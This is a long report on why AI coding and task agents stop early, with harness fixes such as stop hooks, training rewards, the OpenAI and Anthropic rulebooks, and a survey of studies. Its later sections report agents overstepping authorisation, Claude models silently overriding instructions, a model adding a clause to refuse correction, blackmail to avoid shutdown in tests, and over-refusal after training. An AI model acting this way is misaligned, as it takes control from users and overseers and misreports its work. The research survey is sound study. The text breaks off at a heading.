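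OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a similar feature for people who find themselves typing "Keep going" after every turn. Codex continues until it succeeds, reaches a budget limit, or hits a problem that needs the user's help, or until the user pauses or interrupts it.

The strictest version is a stop hook, a check that Claude Code runs every time the main agent finishes responding. It works as follows:

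1. The agent writes a message with no tool call.
2. Claude Code passes the hook that message, a flag showing whether a stop hook has already sent the agent back to work, and a list of any background tasks still running.
3. The hook either lets the turn end or blocks it and gives a reason, such as "the leap-year test still fails".
4. If the hook blocks, the model receives the reason and continues in the same turn.

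The hook can be an ordinary script, a model that judges the information from step 2, or a second agent that can open files and run tools before deciding. A model that reads only the last message can spot a promise, but checking a claim such as "all tests pass" requires running the tests. The list of background tasks helps show whether the agent may have stopped for a good reason, such as waiting for a long build that will trigger it to resume.

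If a check like this caught nine in ten of the stops in the illustrative 50-step jobs described earlier, and the agent then resumed, about 90% of those jobs would finish uninterrupted instead of 36%.

The closest published evidence comes from *When May an Agent Stop?*, in which a stricter stopping rule eliminated unsupported stops in a test with simulated tools.

### Eight blocks in a row

A faulty check could keep an agent running forever, so Claude Code lets stop hooks block the agent from finishing at most eight times in a row. It overrides the next block and ends the turn with a warning. Developers can raise the limit.

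The limit rarely affects an agent that stalls at random. If r is the chance that, after each block, an agent stalls again without calling a tool, the chance of reaching the limit after a first stall is r^8. That is about 0.4% for r = 0.5 and about 43% for r = 0.9. An agent that reaches the limit is probably stuck, so the user should check the reason for the blocks before typing "continue".

But the count returns to zero whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent facing a test that can't pass may run one more command after every block and never reach the limit. To prevent this, Anthropic advises developers to have the hook check the flag from step 2 or the transcript. A hook that always lets the agent stop when the flag is set will never trap it, but the agent can then stop after answering the first block with another promise. Comparing the test results before and after each block would be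 better, since it ends only the runs that make no progress.

Codex has handled the same trade-off differently. At first, its stop hooks could block the agent from stopping only once in a row. A developer named Eternal removed that limit in *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* and wrote that hooks could now "loop forever if they'd like to", so preventing an endless run is up to whoever writes the hook.

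Stop hooks run whenever the agent finishes responding, so they also run when it has asked a necessary question. If the agent needs to know which customer to bill and the tests are failing, a script that checks only the tests will send it back to work without an answer. When a second model acts as the reviewer, Anthropic notes that telling it to find gaps will usually make it report some even when the work is sound, which leads the agent to add unnecessary code. Anthropic recommends limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

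### Reminders late in the context

A system prompt sits near the start of the model's input, and a long job can add hundreds of thousands of tokens after it. Some harnesses therefore repeat important instructions near the end of the input. Restating the goal helped in the customer conversations that Dongre and colleagues studied, though that experiment didn't measure early stopping.

The older method was to insert a reminder before each request and delete it afterwards. This causes problems with the newest models, because their saved reasoning is tied to the exact history before it. If a harness edits that history, Fable 5.2's API returns an error by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenAI's API for GPT-6.2 instead drops the affected reasoning, so the model may repeat earlier work and give worse answers.

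Anthropic's replacement is a system message that expires. The harness adds a fresh copy after each round of tool results and never deletes the old ones. Once a later user message arrives, the API hides the earlier copies from the model and stops charging for them. Anthropic uses this to make Fable 5.1 request several files at once. A developer could use it for an instruction such as "carry out the next step now", but Anthropic reports no results for that use.

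Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API places text in the top-level "instructions" field after the rest of the input instead of before it. OpenAI advises using that field for guidance on the current request and putting lasting rules in a developer message at the beginning. A harness written for an older model may therefore now be putting its whole system prompt at the end without anyone noticing.

Forcing the model to call a tool in every response would keep the agent from promising to act without acting. But the agent could then never write a final answer, so the harness would have to decide when to lift the requirement. Fable 5 accepts forced calls, while Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reject them with an error. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic suggests adding a system message instead, though the model can still disobey it. The message should follow the user's latest one, name the tool, state that the call is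 required, and tell the model to begin its reply with the call.

Reminders can also help when an agent might cut its work short because its context seems to be running out. If a harness has to show Fable 5 a countdown of remaining tokens, Anthropic recommends adding that the model has "ample context remaining" and shouldn't stop, summarise or suggest a new session because of context limits. Hiding the countdown is better where possible, because it removes what triggers the behaviour.

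### Summaries that keep constraints exactly

Anthropic provides a prompt for developers whose harness writes its own compaction summaries. The prompt lists what Fable 5.1 must preserve. The most relevant item is anything the user asked for, decided, ruled out or set as a constraint or boundary, which must be "stated exactly". The summary should stay close to the user's words, but the model can shorten its own explanations to their conclusions.

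Summer Yue's instruction not to act until told to would clearly fall under that item. Anthropic reports only that the model "responds well" to being told what to keep, so it isn't clear how many rules such a prompt would preserve.

Another item on the list, the instruction to keep anything "promised, or expected to happen next", may be riskier. It helps an agent pick up unfinished work, but in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, the agent that sent a friend unrequested film titles was acting on a next step that the summary had added. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring the summary to record who asked for each step.

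A standing rule is safer outside the conversation. Claude Code reads a project's instruction file at the start of each session, and Anthropic lists compaction as another event that triggers loading such files, so a rule in the file should remain available even if the summary omits it. Users can also specify in the file what compaction should preserve, such as test commands and the list of changed files.

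Developers can also compact less often. Rereading stored history with Fable 5.1 costs $0.25 per million tokens, or 2.5% of the normal input price. Rereading a 400,000-token history costs about 10 cents per model call, and Anthropic warns that compacting early to save money may not be worthwhile.

### One stalled turn, measure by measure

Suppose the agent in the leap-year exchange runs in a harness with all these measures. The user reports the failing test and asks for a fix, and the agent replies only that it will look at the test and find the cause.

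The system prompt's instruction to check the last paragraph for promises has already failed. A harness that adds reminders only after tool results hasn't sent one yet, because the agent hasn't called a tool. Sending the sentence through the user-messaging tool would have kept the loop running, but the agent wrote it as plain text. The conversation is too short for compaction.

The phase label is the first check that can catch the stall. If the model marked the sentence as commentary, the harness can detect that the turn has no final answer. If it marked the sentence as final, the stop hook runs the tests, finds the leap-year failure and blocks the turn. The model receives the reason and opens the test file, and the count of blocks returns to zero. The user gets the fix after a short delay.

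The table shows what each measure should do with other possible replies. The last one assumes that only the user knows which calendar the program is meant to follow.

| The agent's last message | Last-paragraph instruction | Phase check | Model that reads the message | Script that runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll look at the test" | Tells the model to act | Catches it if marked as commentary | Catches it | Catches it |
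| "Which test is failing?" | Tells the model to find out | Probably misses it | Catches it if given the earlier messages | Catches it |
| "Patch the function or write a helper?" | Tells the model to choose | Probably misses it | Catches it if told that such choices are routine | Catches it |
| "All tests pass" (untrue) | Doesn't apply | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| "Which calendar does the client use?" | Allows the question | Lets it through | Should let it through | Wrongly blocks it |

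The script catches all four faults but also blocks the one reply that should end the turn. The model that reads messages can instead let the turn end when the agent should keep working. A harness could run the script first and, if the tests fail, ask the model whether the last message is a question that only the user can answer.

### Why the advice changes between models

OpenAI told developers to remove requests for preambles from prompts for GPT-5-Codex because they could make the model stop early. For GPT-5.5, it recommends a preamble of one or two sentences before the first tool call of a multi-step task, in which the model acknowledges the request and states its first step. OpenAI reasons that users notice how long they wait for the first visible text, and that a preamble shortens this wait without changing the task.

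Training is probably part of the explanation, since preambles were unfamiliar to GPT-5-Codex. The software also changed. GPT-5.5 can label the preamble as commentary, so it can write to the user without appearing to have finished. OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates the two causes.

Anthropic's advice on updates has changed too. Some of its earlier models narrated so much that developers added instructions such as "hold all findings for the final response". Anthropic now tells developers to delete those instructions for Fable 5.1, which writes too few updates. Fable 5.2 may make its first tool call without saying what it is about to do, so Anthropic recommends asking for an opening line, in effect a preamble.

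Advice on final checks also differs between models. OpenAI advises asking GPT-6.2 to verify its work before it finishes, whereas Anthropic tells developers to remove such requests from prompts for Opus 5, because it already checks its work and does so excessively when asked. Even closely related models can respond differently to the same instruction. Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests the same instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

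Stronger wording isn't a reliable fix. With Opus 4.5 and 4.6, phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" could make the model use the tool too often, so Anthropic recommends ordinary phrasing. OpenAI similarly recommends using absolute words only for rules with no exceptions. It prefers giving the model a decision rule for judgement calls, such as when to ask a question.

When a technique is described for a particular model, Anthropic advises assuming that it was measured only on that model and testing it before using it on another. A team that changes models should remove the old prompt's instructions against stopping early one at a time, rerunning the same tasks after each removal. If a fault affects only a few turns in a hundred, this could take more than a thousand conversations for each version of the prompt. Smaller teams will often have to rely on the model developer's claims,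 and the developer has published no figures for most of these measures.

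## Training and written rules of conduct

Prompts and stop hooks work around habits that a model already has when a developer starts using it. Those habits come largely from training, in which a company scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rulebooks that describe the behaviour they are training for. Explanations of how training leads a model to stop early are still hypotheses.

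### Rating one reply at a time

Models may learn to hesitate because raters, human or automated, score each reply on its own. A polite question avoids the visible mistakes that an attempt at the task could contain, and the rater doesn't experience the delay the question causes.

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of reading a request correctly. The rater gives 1 to a correct result, 0 to a wrong one and 0.8 to a courteous question:

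act: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

ask: 0.8

Training on these scores favours the question. Now suppose the trainer scores the finished conversation instead, giving 1 for a completed task and subtracting 0.1 for each extra message the user has to send. If the user can put a wrong guess right with one message, the scores become

act: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97

ask: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

and acting wins. If a wrong guess can't be undone, acting earns 0.7 again and the agent should ask. Scoring whole conversations therefore pushes the agent towards the ask-or-act rule, while the single-reply rater prefers the question in both cases.

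This doesn't explain every kind of stall. With the same numbers, the single-reply rater prefers action once the agent is more than 80% sure, so asking which test is failing after the user has named it earns no reward. For announced actions to be rewarded, the rater would also have to miss that the agent didn't act. Someone who reads only the messages might find "I'll now run the tests" cooperative and not notice the missing tool call, but a program that checks the files would give that reply no reward.

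The same kind of training could also produce the opposite fault, where a model passively answers a vague request instead of finding out what the user wants. *CollabLLM* (2025), a study of training models for longer conversations, starts from this complaint. A complete-looking answer can please a rater as much as a polite question does. The coding studies in which agents missed most of the gaps in their instructions fit this possibility better. To decide between the two, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with scores for single replies and one with scores for whole conversations, and count how often each stops early or fails to ask a needed question.

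### Rewards that look ahead

CollabLLM's method gives a reply credit for what happens after it. The trainer takes a conversation up to turn *j*, adds a candidate reply, and has a simulated user and the model carry on from there. The reward is

reward(reply at turn *j*) = average of R(*t*, *g*) over the simulated continuations

where *t* is the whole conversation, including the reply and its continuation, *g* is the user's goal, and R scores how well the conversation served that goal. The trainer repeats this for other candidate replies and then adjusts the model to favour those that lead to better conversations.

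Whether this would discourage empty promises depends on R. An agent might promise to run the tests, then run them only after the simulated user writes "continue". A score based only on the result would not penalise the empty promise. CollabLLM's score also penalises length, but a short promise and a one-word nudge add only a few tokens. To prevent early stopping, a trainer would have to penalise each time the user has to step in.

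The simulation can also lead the agent to underestimate how long it will wait for an answer, because a simulated user replies at once, whereas a person may be asleep. The trainer could penalize questions more heavily in tasks labelled as unattended, so that the agent learns to treat attended and unattended tasks differently.

*CollabLLM* reports that its trained models did better than the baselines in conversations about documents, code and mathematics. It also reports that, in a study with 201 people, users were more satisfied and spent about 10% less time. The results show that looking ahead can improve a chat model, which is encouraging for agents but provides little evidence about whether an agent would issue its tool calls.

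### The reorganised Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026 groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's stated reason in the announcement is that models taking more consequential actions must judge situations their instructions don't address. Most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

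KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new subsection on using context, which is the part of OpenAI's Model Spec closest to early stopping. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. The standing permission covers routine payments, but the new account number is a reason to doubt that it covers this one.

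Two of the other rules concern what an agent infers from a user's behaviour. First, the model shouldn't treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If a user asks to see one change before the agent applies it, or says "just do it" about one edit, the agent shouldn't assume the same applies to later changes. Second, inferred preferences can never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If the developer requires a review, the agent can't skip it, even if it correctly infers from a string of curt messages that the user would like to.

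According to Mowshowitz, under the new text the model should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. This gives the agent a reason to pause even when a request is clear, and a model that applied the rule too widely would question ordinary instructions. OpenAI limits this risk by adding that the model should help users reflect without treating its prediction of what they will eventually choose as their decision.

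Another change lets users explicitly override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, such as spending money or deleting files. The instruction was previously at the root level, where nobody could override it, and is now at the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, because users could already authorise most of what it covers.

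### Scope, and an email clean-up

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave more detail on how an agent should decide when to stop. It required a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between agent and user about which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause. A coding product can set the scope through its design, or the agent can negotiate it at the start of a job. A good scope settles the most consequential doubts early and minimizes later interruptions.

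Every scope also had to include a time limit, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. Stopping at that point counted as compliance, even if work remained. An agent that could get a much better result by going beyond its scope had to say so and ask for approval, even if the action seemed to be in the user's interest.

For ordinary requests, OpenAI wanted the model to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, and so avoid trivial questions. Before a consequential action, it was to lean towards asking if an instruction seemed at odds with what the user otherwise wanted, if the user might have made a slip such as leaving out "not", or if it was unclear who wrote the instruction. The writer would be unclear, for example, if an article the user had pasted ended with a line about forwarding private emails.

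One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to decide when an agent should check with the user before acting. A user asks the agent to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the compliant reply, the agent offers to show a list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether the user agrees. In the reply marked as a violation, the agent starts unsubscribing and deleting immediately.

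The user asked for the deletion, but in the reply OpenAI prefers, the agent restates the task, proposes an alternative and waits. Out of context, this can look like the behaviour that annoys people. OpenAI prefers it because deletion is hard to reverse and the agent could misjudge which emails count as "newsletters I don't read". But the agent could have searched for unopened newsletters first, which changes nothing, and returned with the actual list. A model trained on many examples like this one might learn to answer long requests with a proposal, when it should learn to do so before irreversible steps. Pairing examples where the agent can restore the emails with examples where it can't would teach this distinction better.

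Under the 2025 text, the model also shouldn't let a lower-ranked message change how it interprets a higher-ranked rule, even if the message contains a moral argument, such as a claim that thousands of people will die. A user's complaint that the shop is losing money by the minute may be true and a good reason for the agent to work on the fix first, but the developer's requirement for a review before publication still applies.

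### The two rulebooks compared

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution explains at length what kind of agent Claude should be and why. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec widened the difference. The two companies' guidance is often similar on the practical points relevant here. The table's first column of guidance combines both versions of the Model Spec because the revision barely changed the chain of command.

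| Point | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Assume ordinary goals and skip trivial questions. State an assumption or ask when the matter is unclear, sensitive or costly. | Look for the most plausible reading, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. |
| Checking in during long work | Pause where the agreed scope requires it. | Avoid idle waiting by posing a question while work continues or by keeping choices reversible. Pause before destructive actions. |
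| A blocked task | Say which part can't be done and follow the remaining instructions. | Report that the task can't be done as specified, and don't get round a safeguard to finish it. |
| Disagreement with the user | Give a warning, then respect the user's decision. | Voice the concern, then do it the user's way. |
| Developer against user | The developer's instruction prevails, within OpenAI's own rules. | The developer's usually prevails, but users keep some protections that a developer can't remove. |
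| Two conflicting instructions from the developer | The later message prevails. | The more cautious instruction prevails over the more permissive one. |

The difference in emphasis is clearest in the row on long work. Anthropic suggests ways for the agent to avoid waiting, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on agreeing in advance when the agent will pause. An agent given a vague overnight job would probably start sooner under Anthropic's text. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, it might first list its assumptions for the user to confirm, as in the London trip example.

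The rules in the last row could lead to visibly different behaviour. Suppose a developer's first message requires approval before each edit, and a later one tells the agent to continue without asking. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent makes its edits without asking, while under Anthropic's it may keep asking unless it takes the second message as a change of mind and sees no conflict. A user who saw only the questions would think the agent was ignoring its instructions.

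Neither document supports ending a turn with a promise to do work that the agent could do now. They leave more room for disagreement about when the agent should ask a question, because "truly ambiguous" and "costly" require judgement. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so a rule in the text is evidence of what the company wants but only weak evidence of what a model will do.

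### Rewarding finished work

The most direct way to train an agent to finish its tasks is to reward it when the work passes a check, such as a test suite. If the run ends whenever the agent sends a message without a tool call, an agent that promises to do the work instead of doing it gets no reward. This should strongly discourage stopping early, so it is puzzling that models from 2026 still do it.

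Two features of training could partly explain why an agent promises work and stops before doing it. If the training harness replies "continue" without a penalty, an agent that promises first and works later earns the full reward. Training tasks may also be shorter than real ones, so an agent that begins to stop early only after 200 steps would lose no reward on tasks that take 30. That would fit Anthropic's observation that Fable 5 ends on a promise deep into long sessions, but it is a guess, since Anthropic's guide gives no details of the training.

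Rewarding completion can also teach an agent to stop asking useful questions. If every training task contains all the necessary information, asking questions wastes steps and can't raise the agent's score. The agent learns the same thing if some tasks lack information but nobody in the simulation answers its questions. Training therefore needs some incomplete tasks and a user who can supply the missing information.

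Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, built such a setting, called UserVille, with simulated users whose preferences the researchers could vary. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its scores. Their reward has three parts:

reward = task outcome + question effort + preference adherence

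The first part rewards getting the task right. The second depends on how much effort the user needs to answer the agent's questions, and the third on whether the agent interacted with the user in the way the user had asked. The tasks came from SWE-Bench, which contains real software problems, and BrowseComp-Plus, which contains hard searches for information.

The trained agents beat strong models, including GPT-5, by 16.7 points on average. They asked more targeted questions, and the improvement carried over to preferences and tasks that weren't in the training. The average appears to combine all three dimensions, so it probably doesn't mean the agents finished 16.7 more tasks in every hundred. GPT-5 is also well over a year old, so the result more likely to last is that a model can learn to finish tasks and ask better questions at the same time.

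But the effort of answering a question doesn't show whether the agent needed to ask it. "Shall I apply this?" takes a second to answer, so a reward that counts only the user's effort would barely penalize it, even when the user had already requested the step. Asking the user to find an old contract takes more effort but may be essential. Scoring preference adherence could discourage the first question if the user has said not to ask for approval. For other users, the trainer would need a separate penalty for questions that the conversation or the tools already answer.

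### Setting the price of a question

A fixed penalty can discourage questions that the user would want the agent to ask. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and subtracts 0.05 for each question. The agent then gains from asking only if the answer raises its chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. It gains if the answer raises that chance from 20% to 90%, but not from 90% to 93%, even though a user with an expensive project might gladly spend a minute answering for those three points.

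The reward also has to be lower for a harmful mistake than for a failed task. If emailing a customer list to the wrong company earns 0, the same as a program that doesn't run, the agent has no extra reason to check the address. Suppose the trainer subtracts 20 for such a mistake. A question that lowers the chance of it by one percentage point then raises the expected reward by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, four times the 0.05 deducted for asking.

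These numbers reflect a judgement about how much a user's time is worth, which varies between users. A trainer could indicate that value in the task, for example by saying that the user is away until morning or at the keyboard, and vary the penalty to match. The model might then learn to use such information in deployment, such as when a developer's prompt says that the user is away. The two companies' prompting guides don't describe their training this way.

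### Teaching a model whose instructions prevail

Rewarding a model for finished work doesn't teach it whose instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to teach this. When instructions were compatible, they split one request into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

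The method made GPT-3.5 more resistant to attempts to override its instructions, including kinds absent from the training data, but it also made the model refuse some harmless requests. Because the model is old and the study focused on attackers, the result mainly shows that a ranking of instructions can carry over to new kinds of conflict.

An impatient user's complaint can be a valid instruction in one conversation and not in another. An agent told to "stop asking and just do it" should comply if the user set the rule about asking, but not if the developer requires a manager's sign-off. A model trained only on examples with developers' rules could learn to resist annoyed users in general, and one trained only on examples with users' own rules could learn to give in to them. Training would need to include both kinds of example, with identical complaints, so that the model can't use the user's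 tone to decide whether to comply.

OpenAI gives a model's own earlier messages no authority, so an agent that has asked for approval ten times hasn't created a rule that it must ask again. To teach this, a trainer could start runs from histories full of unkept promises and needless questions, and reward the agent for starting the task right away. Menon and colleagues found that most models in the trading test continued the drift they inherited, while GPT-5.1 recovered. They did not study how training produced that recovery.

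A firm ranking can also cause problems, as when Xu and Wu's coding agents followed outdated instruction files rather than the code they were working on.

### How far training carries over

Developers can't train a model against every way of stopping early, so it matters whether training against one also reduces the others. The best evidence comes from research on a more dramatic kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models not to do this.

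Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test that made it an agent under threat, although the two tasks are quite different. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

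If early stopping works the same way, training on examples that correct "I'll now run the tests" could remove that sentence but not "Shall I run the tests?" Teaching the model why ending a turn without doing the work is a problem for an absent user might prevent both. Anthropic's advice to give Claude the reason for an instruction rests on a similar idea. However, the experiments concern values and character, so the comparison with early stopping is loose. Blackmail is a serious wrong that a model may already represent as one, while ending a turn too soon is a misjudgement about when work is done, and the right choice depends on the task.

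OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values and plans to share the results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A test on early stopping would be simpler than one on values. A researcher could train one copy of a model on corrected examples of announced actions and another on explanations of when to stop and why, then give both copies long jobs that tempt them to offer menus of options or request needless approval. Some jobs would have to lack a necessary fact, because otherwise a copy that had merely learned never to ask would seem better.

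## Acting beyond the request when questions are discouraged

Telling an agent to proceed without asking can stop it from asking necessary questions as well as needless ones. Anthropic warns that its own instruction for Fable 5.1 may have this effect when a request is ambiguous. It tells developers to check the trade-off on their own tasks but doesn't report how often this happens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks 20 needless questions and 10 necessary ones per 100 tasks, and that the instruction cuts these to 4 needless and 6 necessary. At two minutes a question, the user saves 40 minutes, but the agent now guesses in four tasks where it used to ask a necessary question. If two of those guesses are wrong, the instruction saves time only if a wrong guess takes less than 20 minutes to fix on average. A wrong date format would probably take less time than that to fix, but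 recovering wrongly deleted customer records could take days.

Agents also skip necessary questions without being told to. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether coding agents can work like senior engineers. In one of its tasks, the software already had a way to split donations. Claude Opus 5.5 should have pointed to this feature and asked what the user needed, but it built a duplicate with 267 passing tests.

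*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes two other cases. In one, the user asked a Kimi model why it had chosen a silent fallback, and whether another approach would create a duplicate task. The model agreed with both points and edited three files, though the user had not requested any changes. In the other, an agent had used a colleague's account to open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). The user objected and asked whether the agent could close the request or whether the user should do it later. The agent reasoned that closing it would mean using the colleague's account again, and went ahead anyway. The user's message left it unclear whether the agent should do this, and a short question would have resolved the ambiguity.

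### Overreach in one run of five

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents acted beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of test runs. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, developed 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and software.

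Each task has an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing, and one or more specific actions outside the assignment. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any of those actions, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, although the user had authorised it only to read the forum.

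Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Overreach rates ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 configuration. Agents that finished more of their tasks didn't overstep more or less often. The table shows four other comparisons.

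| Comparison | Rates of overreach |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Listed action causes direct harm or doesn't | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious instruction or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or didn't | 14.0% and 21.6% |

Only the last two differences are statistically clear. Ordinary pressure here means conditions such as a vague instruction, an expired permission, or a shortcut that is easier than the approved route. It doesn't include user pressure, because the simulated user replied only when the agent made contact.

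The tasks come from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% isn't a rate for everyday work. *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 19.51%, for harmless coding tasks, but it generates scenarios to bring out overreach, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. On the other hand, Zhang, Li and colleagues counted only the listed actions and would have missed any others.

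Repeated runs suggest that overreach is concentrated in certain tasks. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the share of trios with at least one case would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)^3 ≈ 47%

The actual share was 24%. Overstepping is evidently concentrated in certain combinations of task and agent, so a user's risk depends heavily on the kind of work they delegate.

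The last row of the table seems to support asking, but agents that ask may be more careful in other ways, and the researchers warn against attributing the difference to the questions. Many questions also came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it first made contact after its first unauthorised action. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy person might not do.

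Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't add or remove any instruction about asking, so their study can't show whether a prompt like Anthropic's increases overreach.

### Adding and removing instructions

Other experiments did change the instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared harmless requests with and without a block of text stating what the user consented to, keeping everything else identical. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped with the block, but did so in 17.1% without it. Across the models that the researchers ran in several products, deleting the block raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points.

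A developer who discourages questions can therefore reduce the risk by stating the limits clearly. Anthropic reports a similar result for Fable 5.1, which sometimes fixes nearby code or adds more tests than a change needs. Telling the model to report these extras instead of making them substantially reduced how often it made them, with no measurable loss in task success. But a developer can only state the limits they foresee. Qu and colleagues think the consent block let agents match the text instead of working out the boundary.

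Qu and colleagues also found a large difference between harnesses. OpenHands, which they say asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Zhang, Li and colleagues found almost no difference, with 18.1% for OpenHands and just under 20% for the other two harnesses they tested. One possible reason is that Qu and colleagues scored overreach separately from finishing the task. An agent that stops to ask and gets no answer won't overstep, but it won't finish either. In the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a simulated user answered, and agents in OpenHands completed 91% of their tasks. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so this explanation is only a guess.

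*ClashBench* (2026) tested the effect of adding a single sentence to tasks where an agent might shut down someone else's program to complete its own job. One sentence was a request to avoid affecting existing work, and another was permission to stop other programs if necessary. The sentences changed what agents did once they had noticed the conflict, but the request didn't eliminate harmful shutdowns.

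An added instruction can also remove a limit by accident. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), one model usually refused irreversible actions that the user's stored preferences forbade, such as deleting accounts or emailing clients outside set hours. The researchers then added a line giving a set of procedural documents "absolute and total precedence". They meant the line for routine conflicts between sources, but it stopped the model from protecting the user's wishes.

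*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident closer to the trade-off in Anthropic's warning. The agent had general instructions to be resourceful before asking, and a later message told it not to install a particular tool. After someone forwarded it ordinary content, the agent acted on the general instructions and overrode the prohibition. This is one incident, and the explanation is the researchers' interpretation, but it shows how an instruction against needless questions could compete with an explicit "no".

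Telling agents to ask first doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Worse Together* (2026), personal agents assembled a shared food order under a rule not to change another user's items before hearing from that user's agent. Written house rules raised the share of orders that respected users' requests from 44% to 58% with Claude Opus 5, and from 37% to 61% with Claude Sonnet 5. But over 90% of the edits that overrode another user's items came before any message from that user's agent.

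### Silent changes to the request

An agent can also depart from a request by quietly altering the result. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested each of 15 models on 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or updating an internal programming interface, for a total of 2,175 evaluations. A response was a silent override if the model weakened or changed an instruction without flagging it. A model could pass by writing what the user wanted and keeping its suggestions separate.

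Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 62 of the 145 requests (43%) and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 43 (30%). Gemini 4 Neon followed at 14% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12%. The other 11 models averaged about 4.5%. Legal work had the highest rates, at 71% for the two Claude models and 20% for the rest, though the Claude figure comes from only about two dozen drafts.

AlShikh is co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, which offers businesses its own language models. Anthropic competes for the same customers, so AlShikh has a commercial interest in the ranking. The Claude results are also incomplete, since the reported percentages imply that about 11 of Opus 5.5's evaluations and 25 of Fable 5.2's produced no usable result. Excluding those evaluations raises the two rates to 46% and 36%, respectively.

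The ranking depends even more on the judging, and AlShikh's abstract gives no error rate for it. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of faithful drafts, that alone could account for most of the overrides by the 11 lowest-scoring models, but not for the Claude rates. However, a judge that treated any protective clause as an override would penalise cautious writers most, and a lawyer might regard some of those clauses as ordinary drafting. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates need an independent check.

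AlShikh then objected to 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns. In 75% of these cases, the model admitted to substituting its own judgement. In another 20%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions don't show that the model restored the user's wording, and they may be sycophantic, since they came under repeated questioning.

Other researchers have reported some evidence of silent departures from requests. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026), Lundqvist describes asking Opus 5.5 to write training material that made it believable for a model to accept correction "even in extreme cases". Opus added a clause letting the model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent, and the experiment failed. When Lundqvist pressed it, Opus acknowledged that he hadn't requested the clause, but its records gave no reason for the addition.

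*Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) describes 325,000 experiments in which agents chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of the 13 agents chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for other users who made the same request. Some still acted on a user's apparent wealth when told to find the cheapest option. A user who saw only the final choice would have no obvious reason to object.

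### Knowing when to give up

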